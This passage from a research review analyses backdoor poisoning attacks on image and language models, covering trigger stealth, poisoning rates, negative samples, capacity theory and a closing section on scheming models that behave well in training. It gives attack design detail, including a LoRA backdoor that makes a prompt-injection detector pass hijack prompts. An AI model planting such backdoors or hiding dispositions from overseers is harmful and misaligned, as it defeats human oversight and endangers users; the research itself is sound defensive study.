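Both papers state that clean accuracy matches that of ordinary models, but neither gives a score for an unpoisoned network, so the figures can rule out only a large loss. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran also trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different random warp. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a spread of 0.08 points, and ASR averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21. The clean accuracy of 94.15% in the table is 0.27 points below the average of the eight, more than three times the spread, so something other than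 the choice of warp probably affected it.

Li and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 200 classes to compare their attack with a patch, a blended overlay and an unpoisoned network. They conclude that their attack works with or without defences. A 10% poisoning rate puts about 10,000 poisoned images in the target class alongside 500 genuine ones. Overall accuracy would barely reflect damage to that class, because it is only one of 200.

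When Nguyen and Tran made the warp very weak, ASR fell on CIFAR-10 but clean accuracy stayed stable, even though a tenth of the samples had false labels that the network couldn't account for. They explain that the network treats such a minority as label noise. In the MNIST brightness experiment, by contrast, the faintest square came with a large loss of clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of only 5%. The attacker's control over training may explain the difference. If the training program chooses new images to poison on every pass through the data, each image has its true label nine times out of ten, which makes the false labels easier to override.

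### Why attackers add negative samples

Giving each image its own trigger doesn't ensure that the network will respond only to the trigger made for that image. When Nguyen and Tran trained an input-aware attack without negative samples, clean accuracy and ASR were as good as with them, but accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger was only about 10%. The network had learned to respond to any pattern that resembled the generator's output.

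WaNet behaved similarly. When trained without negatives, the network reacted to small pixel-level side effects of warping rather than to the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran discovered this with a tool that searches for the smallest pattern that can push any image into a given class. For this network, the tool found a few scattered dots.

Negative samples remove the easier rule by contradicting it. In the input-aware attack, they are images that carry another image's pattern and keep their true label. In WaNet, they are images bent by a randomly altered version of the warp, again with their true label. If there are $r$ negatives for every poisoned sample and the network can't tell the two apart, a sample that looks triggered has the target label only

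$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

of the time. The input-aware attack used equal numbers, so this share is one half. WaNet used twice as many negatives as poisoned samples, which makes it one third. A network that reacted to every warp would then be wrong on most warped images, and it can reduce its training error only by learning which warp is the real one.

Training images with false triggers can't help if those triggers are identical to the real ones. Without the reward for variety, the generator drew the same pattern on every image, so images with that pattern sometimes had their true label and sometimes the target label. Clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy with a false trigger all stayed at 10%. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the contradictory labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because four-fifths of the samples were still clean and correctly labelled, and a network can normally learn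 from those. Joint training of the generator and classifier probably broke down altogether.

### How negative samples use up clean data

When an attack only alters data, each negative sample replaces a clean one. An input-aware attack with 10% poison and 10% negatives leaves 80% of the images untouched, and WaNet, with 10% poison and 20% negatives, leaves 70%. A patch attack with 10% poison and no negatives leaves 90%.

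In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that clean accuracy fell for WaNet at poisoning rates above 0.3 and for the input-aware attack above 0.4. They attribute this to a shortage of benign data, since at a rate of 0.5 only 30% of the samples remain benign for WaNet and 40% for the input-aware attack. Besides the poisoned images, WaNet alters another 20% of the data and the input-aware attack another 10%, so both declines begin when the untouched share falls below half ($1 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 1 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.5$). Zhu and colleagues report no such decline for the plain patch, which leaves half the data untouched even at 0.5, the highest rate they tried. This supports their explanation.

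However, these measurements all come from networks trained with the paper's own defence, which lets a side branch absorb the backdoor and then removes the branch. Because negative samples resemble poisoned samples, the branch may also have absorbed some of what the network needed for ordinary images. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy an undefended network would lose at those rates.

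An earlier experiment suggests that input-specific triggers might reduce clean accuracy little, even at high poisoning rates, if the attacker controls training. Nguyen and Tran varied the poisoning rate of the undefended input-aware attack from 2.5% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and describe clean accuracy as stable. On every pass, their program randomly leaves each image alone, poisons it or turns it into a negative. Even with 50% poison and 10% negatives, each image appears untouched in about 240 of the 600 training passes. Because the poisoning rate in such an attack is a probability per pass, the network sees more distinct clean images than it would with a fixed poisoned dataset of the same nominal rate.

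### How negative samples can weaken the backdoor

Negative samples train the network when not to activate the backdoor, but too many of them may also suppress it when the real trigger is present. The clearest data come from language models. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the trigger into two common words, one in the instruction and the other in the text to be processed. The backdoor is meant to work only when both words are in their assigned places.

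Huang and colleagues first added two kinds of negatives, each containing just one of the words. The models still reacted when both words appeared together in the wrong place, a combination absent from the training data. They had apparently learned the simpler rule that both words must occur somewhere. Preventing this took three more kinds of negatives, for a total of five. Even without misplaced words, a trigger split over $n$ parts has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations, so the number that negatives must cover to make the trigger precise rises quickly, from two for two parts to thirty for five.

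One experiment varied only the number of negatives when fine-tuning GPT-J-6B to name the emotion in short messages, with poisoned samples equal to 3% of the training set. When each kind of negative was half as numerous as the poison, the instruction word alone produced the target answer for 35.1% of the messages that should have received a different one. With equal numbers, this fell to 3.4%. The sample counts help explain the drop. Two of the five kinds of negative have the first trigger word in the instruction, so among the added samples with that word there, half were poisoned in the first run and a third in the second. Huang and colleagues found that more negatives could also lower ASR slightly.

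ASR fell more when Huang and colleagues raised the amounts of poison and negatives together. Raising the poisoning rate from 3% to 5% reduced ASR from 94.5% to 76.7% for BLOOM-7B and from 96.5% to 50.3% for LLaMA-30B. At a rate of 10%, LLaMA-30B returned to 100%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had temporarily overlearned the negatives. That is possible, but the ratio of negatives to poison was the same at every rate, and they repeated the evaluation three times without reporting repeated training runs. Changing only the random seed moved ASR by more than this in Pallakonda and colleagues' agent experiments, so chance could produce such a drop. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models need more poison is open to the same doubt because it rests on the same runs.

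Huang and colleagues added these negatives to the full training set, so they didn't replace any clean data. At a nominal poisoning rate of 10%, the five kinds of negatives add another 50%, so poisoned samples make up only 6.25% of the final data. Across three sizes of LLaMA and five poisoning rates, all fifteen backdoored models had higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned model of the same size, by 0.1 to 2.9 points on 1,000 test messages. The additions are extra copies of training messages, most with correct answers, and they enlarge the training set by 90% at the highest poisoning rate. The extra training could account for the gain unless the training runs were equally long.

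### Fixed and varying triggers at the same dose

If a more complex trigger lowers clean accuracy, the drop should appear when the dataset, network and poisoning rate are the same. Zhu and colleagues' results allow this comparison because they also trained networks without any defence. Their attacker could only alter the data, even in the two attacks where the attacker originally controlled training. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

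| Dataset and network | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.36 / 100 | 94.57 / 99.76 | 94.21 / 95.84 | 94.66 / 95.18 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.49 / 100 | 94.39 / 99.61 | 92.44 / 97.36 | 92.98 / 92.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73.14 / 100 | 75.93 / 99.52 | 74.26 / 94.29 | not tested |
| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 96.39 / 100 | 96.44 / 100 | 94.61 / 89.41 | not tested |

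The varying triggers had a lower ASR in every row, by 2 to 11 points. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, a small network, where ASR was 99.9% for the patch, 92.3% for WaNet and 85.0% for the input-aware attack. These results are consistent enough to suggest that a family of changes is harder to learn than a fixed pattern, although the negatives could explain some of the difference.

The clean accuracy results are less consistent. The input-aware attack scored 0.3 points above the patch with one network and 0.5 below it with the other. WaNet scored below the patch in three of the four rows and above it on CIFAR-100, but below the blended overlay in all four. The two fixed triggers, neither of which uses negatives, differed from each other by as much as 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. A one-point difference between a fixed and a varying trigger is therefore weak evidence about the effect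 of trigger complexity.

Only the WRN-16-1 results on CIFAR-10 include an unpoisoned baseline, 91.19%. The patch lost 0.7 points, the blended overlay 0.9 and WaNet 1.5. The square-root rule for missing data predicts a loss of 0.5 points when 90% of the images are untouched and 1.7 when 70% are. The 1.7 figure is too pessimistic because it assumes that the network learns nothing from the negatives, which are recognisable pictures with correct labels. Still, WaNet's extra loss is no larger than the extra images it alters could explain, so these results don't show that the warp's complexity lowers accuracy further. A patch attack with 20% of the data turned into negatives would be a fairer comparison for WaNet.

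The PreAct-ResNet18 results can also be compared with those in the original papers, which used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. In the 2026 runs, clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower for both attacks, while ASR was 2.2 points lower for WaNet and 6.6 points lower for the input-aware attack. The loss of control over training may explain part of this, especially for the input-aware attack, whose generator and classifier originally adapted to each other. The training recipes also differed, as Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 passes, against about 600 in the original input-aware experiments.

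Another way to test complexity is to keep the same trigger but make the response harder to learn. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, so every class is a target. On CIFAR-10, switching to all-to-all lowered WaNet's ASR from 99.6% to 93.4% and the input-aware attack's from 99.3% to 93.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 94.2% to 94.4% for WaNet and from 94.7% to 94.5% for the input-aware attack.

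Nguyen and Tran attribute the lower ASR to the changing target. The network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one, so ASR should rarely exceed clean accuracy by much. WaNet's results on CelebA, a set of face photographs, fit this explanation closely, with clean accuracy of 78.7% and ASR of 78.6%. The more complicated backdoor thus seems to have worked almost every time the network recognised the image, without visibly reducing clean accuracy.

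There is less evidence at lower poisoning rates, and some of it conflicts. Tajalli and colleagues measured WaNet's large loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, but in Zhu and colleagues' runs on the same dataset at 10%, WaNet had higher clean accuracy than the patch. The two studies used different training procedures, and Zhu and colleagues give no unpoisoned score for CIFAR-100, so the size of WaNet's loss there is uncertain.

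*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists 10% as the minimum poisoning rate at which WaNet exceeds a 90% attack success rate, compared with 7% for the plain patch. The 7% can't be a general minimum, because Lukas and Kerschbaum's patch needed far less poison. The 10% is the rate WaNet's inventors chose, so it may be no closer to the true minimum.

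## Whether a stealthier backdoor uses more of the network

Triggers that vary from image to image succeed less often than fixed ones, but the clean accuracy figures don't show whether learning to recognise them leaves a network less able to do anything else. A backdoor can crowd out the clean task only if the two compete for a limited resource. Papers usually call this resource "capacity", but they use the word for at least four different things.

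In the most literal sense, a backdoor uses more of the network if it needs more parameters or neurons. An experimenter can measure how many it needs by shrinking the network, or deleting neurons, until the backdoor stops working.

Another measure is the model's effective degrees of freedom, which describe how closely it can fit its training data. A penalty on complicated solutions lowers this number without removing any parameters. In ridge regression, which penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, an independent pattern of strength $\sigma$ in the data contributes $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$ degrees of freedom. A pattern of strength 9 contributes 0.9 when $\lambda$ is 1, but only 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 9.

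Capacity can also mean training steps or computation per input. A network that takes longer to learn a trigger may have less time to refine the clean task. An ordinary image network performs the same multiplications on every image whether or not it has a backdoor, so the image attacks described so far add no computation per input. Computation per input could matter for language models that write out their reasoning, because they can write more for some inputs than for others.

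### When a network has room for a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask what makes a backdoor possible. They assume two classes and a true classifier $h^*$ that labels every input correctly. The learner picks any classifier from a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$ that makes no errors on the training data. The trigger must not change an input's true class.

Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity counts how many extra groups of inputs the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label independently of the clean task. It is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate groups of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each group, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ gives those labels and still agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs with probability 1. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when this number, counted over groups of triggered inputs,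 is at least 1.

A capacity of 1 is sufficient because $\mathcal{H}$ then contains a classifier that is right on clean inputs and gives every triggered input the attacker's label. A perfect fit to the poisoned training set therefore exists, and any perfect fit must agree with the attacker on the poisoned samples. With enough of those samples, standard learning theory guarantees that it also agrees on most new triggered inputs. The number needed is of order

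$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest number of points to which classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can give every combination of labels. The number of clean samples doesn't appear, which fits the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues later found in language models.

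A capacity of at least 1 is also necessary, roughly because a perfectly backdoored classifier and the true one both label clean inputs correctly but give triggered inputs opposite labels. The set $\mathcal{H}$ can therefore label the triggered inputs either way without changing the labels of the clean ones, which is what a capacity of 1 means.

The simplest example is a linear classifier with an unused input direction. Every clean input is a point $(x_1, 0)$, where $x_1$ lies between 1 and 2 for the positive class and between −2 and −1 for the negative class. The classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the class from the sign. Classifying clean data correctly requires a positive $w_1$ but places no constraint on $w_2$. An attacker takes some negative points, adds 0.1 to their second coordinate and labels them positive. With $w_1 = 1$, a poisoned point at $x_1 = -2$ scores $-2 +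 0.1w_2$ and the others score higher, so any $w_2$ above 20 fits all the poisoned points while clean accuracy stays at 100%.

Manoj and Blum show that if the clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$, which leaves room for that many backdoors at once. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, a random direction usually works, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leave unused.

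### Why room for a backdoor is not a price

Memorisation capacity can't measure how much a backdoor reduces clean accuracy, because its definition requires the backdoored classifier to agree with the true one on clean inputs with probability 1. An attack that succeeded on every triggered input but misclassified one clean input in a million would not meet the definition.

Manoj and Blum give an example in which the capacity is zero. The clean data fill a convex region and the classifiers are linear with boundaries through the origin, so any rotation of the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs. Here the theorem rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but not one that lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point.

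Memorisation capacity also does not reflect how faint the trigger is, because a fainter trigger needs a larger weight rather than more weights. If the attacker in the example above adds 0.01 instead of 0.1, the backdoor still uses one weight and one unit of capacity, but the weight must now exceed 200.

This matters if the learner limits the size of its weights. Manoj and Blum consider triggers no longer than the margin (the distance from the best boundary to the nearest clean point) and a learner that caps the length of the weight vector at one divided by the margin. With enough poison in the training set, no classifier under the cap can fit all the data with the required confidence. In the example, the margin is 1, so the cap is also 1, which rules out a weight of 20. The failure to fit would also be a warning that something is wrong with the data. In a linear model, then, a stealthier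 trigger needs larger weights but no more parameters.

### One neuron, and borrowed features

The linear example uses a direction that the clean data leave empty. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied what happens when a model can also build a feature for the trigger. Their model adds a single quadratic neuron to a linear classifier:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

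The data come from two Gaussian classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels of those samples, so the poisoning rate is $\pi/2$. Without poison, $\beta$ is zero and the neuron doesn't affect the score. If $u$ points along the trigger, poison makes $\beta$ negative, with a magnitude proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Because the neuron squares its input, it shifts the score of a triggered sample in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. In a purely linear model, the shift is proportional to only $\pi\alpha^2$.

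For a given ASR, the trigger strength required in the linear model is therefore proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, which is the square law already derived for dose and visibility. With the extra neuron, the required strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, so an attacker who cuts the poison to a hundredth needs a trigger about three times as strong, compared with ten times in the linear model. In both models, clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order $\pi^2$.

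Seddik and Seddik also trained both models on Gaussian data with the means and covariances of real image classes. When these came from two MNIST digits, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, ASR was 97% with the neuron and 15% without it. The attack also worked with a weaker trigger on an ordinary neural network that could learn its own features than on one whose features stayed almost fixed during training.

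By this account a backdoor needs very few neurons, but the model doesn't cover the case where neurons are scarce. Its clean task is linear and leaves the quadratic neuron idle, so it always has spare capacity. The theory also doesn't explain why the poison count would stay constant, although Seddik and Seddik offer it as a mechanism for this. At a fixed trigger strength, a constant $\pi\alpha^4$ means a constant fraction of poison, so the count would have to grow with the dataset.

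Deep networks may need even less extra capacity for a backdoor because they can reuse what they have already learned. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and examined the features just before the network's last layer. For clean images, the average features of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced those distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. Evidently, the network only had to learn to move triggered images close to the target class, because its existing last layer could then classify them as that class.

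In a language model, a backdoor can depend on a fairly specific part of the network. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, replaced internal signals in a backdoored model to see which ones the backdoor depended on. Replacing the signals in one type of layer, in the middle and later parts of the model, cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. This shows where the backdoor operates but not how many neurons it uses, since each of those layers contains thousands.

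### How flexibility affects learning a backdoor

The clearest evidence that a faint trigger needs a more flexible model comes from Cinà and colleagues. They summarise each of their backdoor learning curves, which plot the loss $L$ on triggered test images against the weight $b$ on the poisoned samples, by its slope at the start,

$$-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{dL}{db}\bigg|_{b=0}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is now the usual constant. The slope lies between −1 and 1, and a value near zero means that the poison hardly affects triggered images. Although Cinà and colleagues describe this as the speed of learning, it doesn't count training steps. It measures how far the best-fitting model moves for a small amount of extra weight on the poison. A strong penalty on large weights makes the model stiffer, so it moves less. The experiment therefore concerns degrees of freedom.

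They trained several kinds of classifier to separate two classes, using 1,500 training images and up to 50 combinations of settings for each kind. At a 10% poisoning rate, a wide range of settings kept clean accuracy high while blocking the backdoor, so the classifiers needed less flexibility to learn the clean task than to learn the backdoor. Raising the poisoning rate made the learning curves steeper.

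Doubling the width of the trigger patch, or making a full-image trigger more visible, shrank the range of settings in which the backdoor failed. Some models were too constrained to learn the smaller or fainter trigger but could learn the larger or more visible one. A stealthier trigger therefore takes more degrees of freedom to learn, though it does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. Among classifiers flexible enough to learn the backdoor, the loss on clean images hardly changed even with a high poison fraction.

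In the linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, as in the two-dimensional example. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar pattern for larger and more visible triggers, which doesn't support the idea that fainter triggers make the weights grow more. But the stronger triggers also had a higher ASR, and a fair comparison of weights would hold ASR constant.

A linear model can't learn some backdoors at any setting. Adding a fixed pattern to an image shifts a linear score by the same amount whatever the image shows, so one trigger can't switch the model's prediction from class A to class B and also from B to A. Cinà and colleagues had to use a separate trigger for each class.

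### Lower degrees of freedom, lower ASR and lower accuracy

Granziol found a less comfortable trade-off in deep networks. The defence adds a penalty of strength $\kappa$ on how steeply the loss changes when the input changes. For kernel ridge regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide networks, the effective degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa) = \mathrm{tr}\big[K(K + \lambda I + \kappa G)^{-1}\big].$$

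The matrix $K$ measures how similar the training samples are to one another, and $G$ measures how quickly those similarities change as the inputs change. Granziol proves that increasing $\kappa$ lowers the degrees of freedom and raises the training error.

The table shows results for a deep residual network at a 2% poisoning rate. The paper's version has no dataset label, but the experiments in that part of the paper used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent.

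| Penalty $\kappa$ | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 / 82.10 | 84.19 / 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 / 71.96 | 82.28 / 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 / 6.63 | 79.05 / 70.68 |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty had almost eliminated the backdoor, but clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points but brought ASR back to 71%. Both scores were then almost the same as with the middle penalty after 90 passes, so much of the strongest penalty's effect was to delay the backdoor.

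Longer training slightly improved the trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy. At an ASR of 82%, clean accuracy was 80.9% with the weakest penalty and short training, and 82.3% with the middle penalty and long training. The table gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so the 1.4-point gain is suggestive at best.

Granziol calls the trade-off unavoidable, but the theorem covers only error on the training data, and a model that fits its training data less closely can be more accurate on new data. Cinà and colleagues found settings that blocked the backdoor with negligible loss of clean accuracy. Their two-class tasks were much easier than classifying ten or a hundred kinds of object, so they probably left more of the model's flexibility unused. The amount of clean accuracy a defence has to lose seems to depend on whether the clean task needs the same flexibility as the backdoor.

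### A backdoor that leaves almost no curvature

Some detectors look for inputs at which a small change would greatly affect the model, since a backdoor ought to make the model very sensitive to the trigger. Granziol shows that this sign can be almost absent. Let $r$ be the distance between a triggered test input and the poisoned training samples, and $\ell$ the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. For a common type of kernel, the curvature that the backdoor causes at the triggered input is

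$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2,$$

where $\Delta f$ is how far the poison moves the model's score. When $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, bringing the triggered input ten times closer to the poison hardly changes $\Delta f$ but divides the curvature by a hundred. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. The clustering of triggered images around the target class in CIFAR-10 suggests that real networks come near it, although their clusters are looser than the theory assumes.

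Low curvature doesn't mean that the backdoor uses little capacity, because the formula describes the model at the triggered input, where the output has already levelled off at the attacker's label. The output still has to change somewhere between the clean input and the triggered one, and a fainter trigger makes that change steeper.

A trigger that is hard to see can be easier to find this way than a visible one. Granziol repeated the experiment with the warp attack and found a grid pattern in the direction of greatest curvature at a poisoning rate of only 0.1%. Granziol describes the comparison with the visible trigger as anecdotal.

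### Larger networks and higher-rank adapters

Studies that vary the number of parameters mostly find that larger models are easier to backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. The backdoor was easy to insert when the model's internal vectors had 100 or more dimensions, but became harder to insert as they shrank towards 25. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes image models that learn which items belong together. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Abad and colleagues also concluded that large image networks are more vulnerable.

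A small model may simply be worse at learning anything, including a backdoor. In the federated experiments, smaller models also did worse on the main task. The same was true of Cinà and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. With 5% poison and 10 passes through the data, ASR was 72% for ResNet-50 and 42% for ResNet-18, which has about half as many parameters, but ResNet-50 also had higher clean accuracy (97.8% against 95.9%). With 15% poison, the ASR gap shrank to 6 points, so more poison largely made up for the smaller network.

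Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows a better-controlled test, because the number of trainable parameters can change while the clean task stays easy. LoRA leaves a language model's original weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of those thin matrices, and doubling it doubles the number of trainable parameters.

Lelle fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor made it classify such prompts as harmless when they began with a citation of a technical standard. With 25 poisoned prompts added to 546 clean ones, average ASR over three seeds was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was 96.3% at rank 8 and 95.4% at rank 32, a difference of about one prompt in a test set of 116.

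At rank 16, ASR was 46% with 18 poisoned prompts and 56% with 19. Halving the rank therefore had about the same effect as removing six of the 25 poisoned prompts. A shortage of parameters may not be the only reason the rank-8 adapter did worse. Every run lasted 200 steps, and the rank-8 adapter might have learned the backdoor fully with more training. Adapters also usually multiply their correction by a factor that shrinks as the rank rises, so changing the rank changes the effective step size.

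*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also reports stable clean performance and weaker resistance to backdoors at high rank, in tests of ranks from 4 to 512. However, low rank made models more vulnerable to poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy.

### Whether stealthy triggers take longer to learn

A faint trigger could take longer to learn even if it needs no extra parameters. Li and Liu's theory of a two-layer network predicts this. Granziol's results are also consistent with it, because penalizing sharp changes mainly delayed the backdoor.

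Researchers disagree about whether networks learn the backdoor or the clean task first when the trigger is visible. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) proposes using the distinctive way networks learn backdoored samples to train clean models on poisoned data. It mentions an earlier finding that networks are more accurate on clean samples early in training, but objects that the study covered only simple patch attacks. Zhu and colleagues' side branch picked up poisoned samples early, but they had designed it to favour triggers.

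The order in which a network learns the backdoor and the clean task could well depend on the trigger. A network can learn an opaque square almost at once, but it may not learn a weak warp until it has fitted most of the clean images and the remaining errors are mainly on poisoned ones. Plotting training error separately for clean and poisoned samples, at several trigger strengths, would show whether this happens.

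### How to test stealth against capacity

None of these experiments varied both the size of one architecture and the faintness of the trigger. Lelle's experiments come close because they tested two triggers, but they varied the rank for only one. The other trigger, made of common English words, was tested at rank 16 and reached an attack success rate of only 79% with the same 25 poisoned prompts.

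Zhu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks allow a rough comparison. Attack success rate was lower on WRN-16-1 than on the much larger ResNet-18, by 0.1 points for the plain patch, 3.5 for WaNet and 10 for the input-aware attack. We would expect this order if triggers that vary between images need more capacity. However, the two networks differ in design as well as size, and the two attacks with varying triggers also use negative samples, which give the network more to learn.

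A proper experiment would train one architecture at perhaps five widths, from just large enough for the clean task to one with ample spare capacity. At each width, it would test an opaque patch, the same patch at low opacity and a warp, adjusting the number of poisoned examples until all three reached the same ASR. If stealth uses up capacity, the clean accuracy lost to the low-opacity patch and the warp should grow as the network narrows, and the loss from the opaque patch should grow less.

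Narrow networks might also lose more clean accuracy from false labels, so each poisoned network would need two controls. One would train on the remaining clean images alone. The other would train on those images plus the same mislabelled images without a trigger, which would show how much accuracy is lost when nothing in the image predicts the false label. This loss alone could explain Flynn and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength. Deleting neurons from the trained networks until ASR collapsed would then directly measure how many each backdoor needs, and repeating some runs with longer training would show whether a network lacked capacity or just learned slowly.

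### What planted backdoors suggest about hidden dispositions

The resources a backdoor uses are also relevant to a debate about unpoisoned AI models. Some researchers worry that a model could behave well throughout training while being disposed to act differently in other circumstances. One reply is that the model would need resources to recognise those circumstances and produce the other behaviour, and that if those resources could have improved its performance in training, then training should favour models without the disposition.

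Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a version of this argument based on computation per input, often called the speed argument. A model that really shares its developers' aims has more computation left for the task than one that only pretends to, because it doesn't have to work out what the developers want and why it should pretend.

A simple conditional behaviour can be deliberately trained into a model with no measurable effect on its ordinary work. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent checked the year in its instructions and still issued the correct command as often as an unpoisoned one. Lelle also cites the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which triggered behaviour survived standard safety training. If a hidden behaviour took up much of a model's capacity, it should have been easier to remove with that training.

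These backdoors need little computation partly because their triggers are simple. The speed argument is about models that judge whether a situation is a test, which takes far more work than matching a phrase or a date. An experiment that addressed this argument more directly would train a model to recognise its trigger only through several steps of reasoning, limit how many words it could write before answering, and measure how much its ordinary answers got worse.

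Even that experiment couldn't show whether hidden dispositions arise unprompted, because poisoned samples reward the backdoor directly. A planted backdoor survives if this reward exceeds the penalty it incurs in training. Without poison there is no such reward, so even a tiny penalty might remove the behaviour, or training might never produce it. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the neuron that detects the trigger has a weight of exactly zero when there is no poison. This is weak evidence against unprompted dispositions, because nothing in the model's clean task could have produced one. In a real system, a hidden disposition might be tied to abilities that training does reward, such as planning or modelling what people want, and could then persist despite a much larger penalty than any of these experiments measured.
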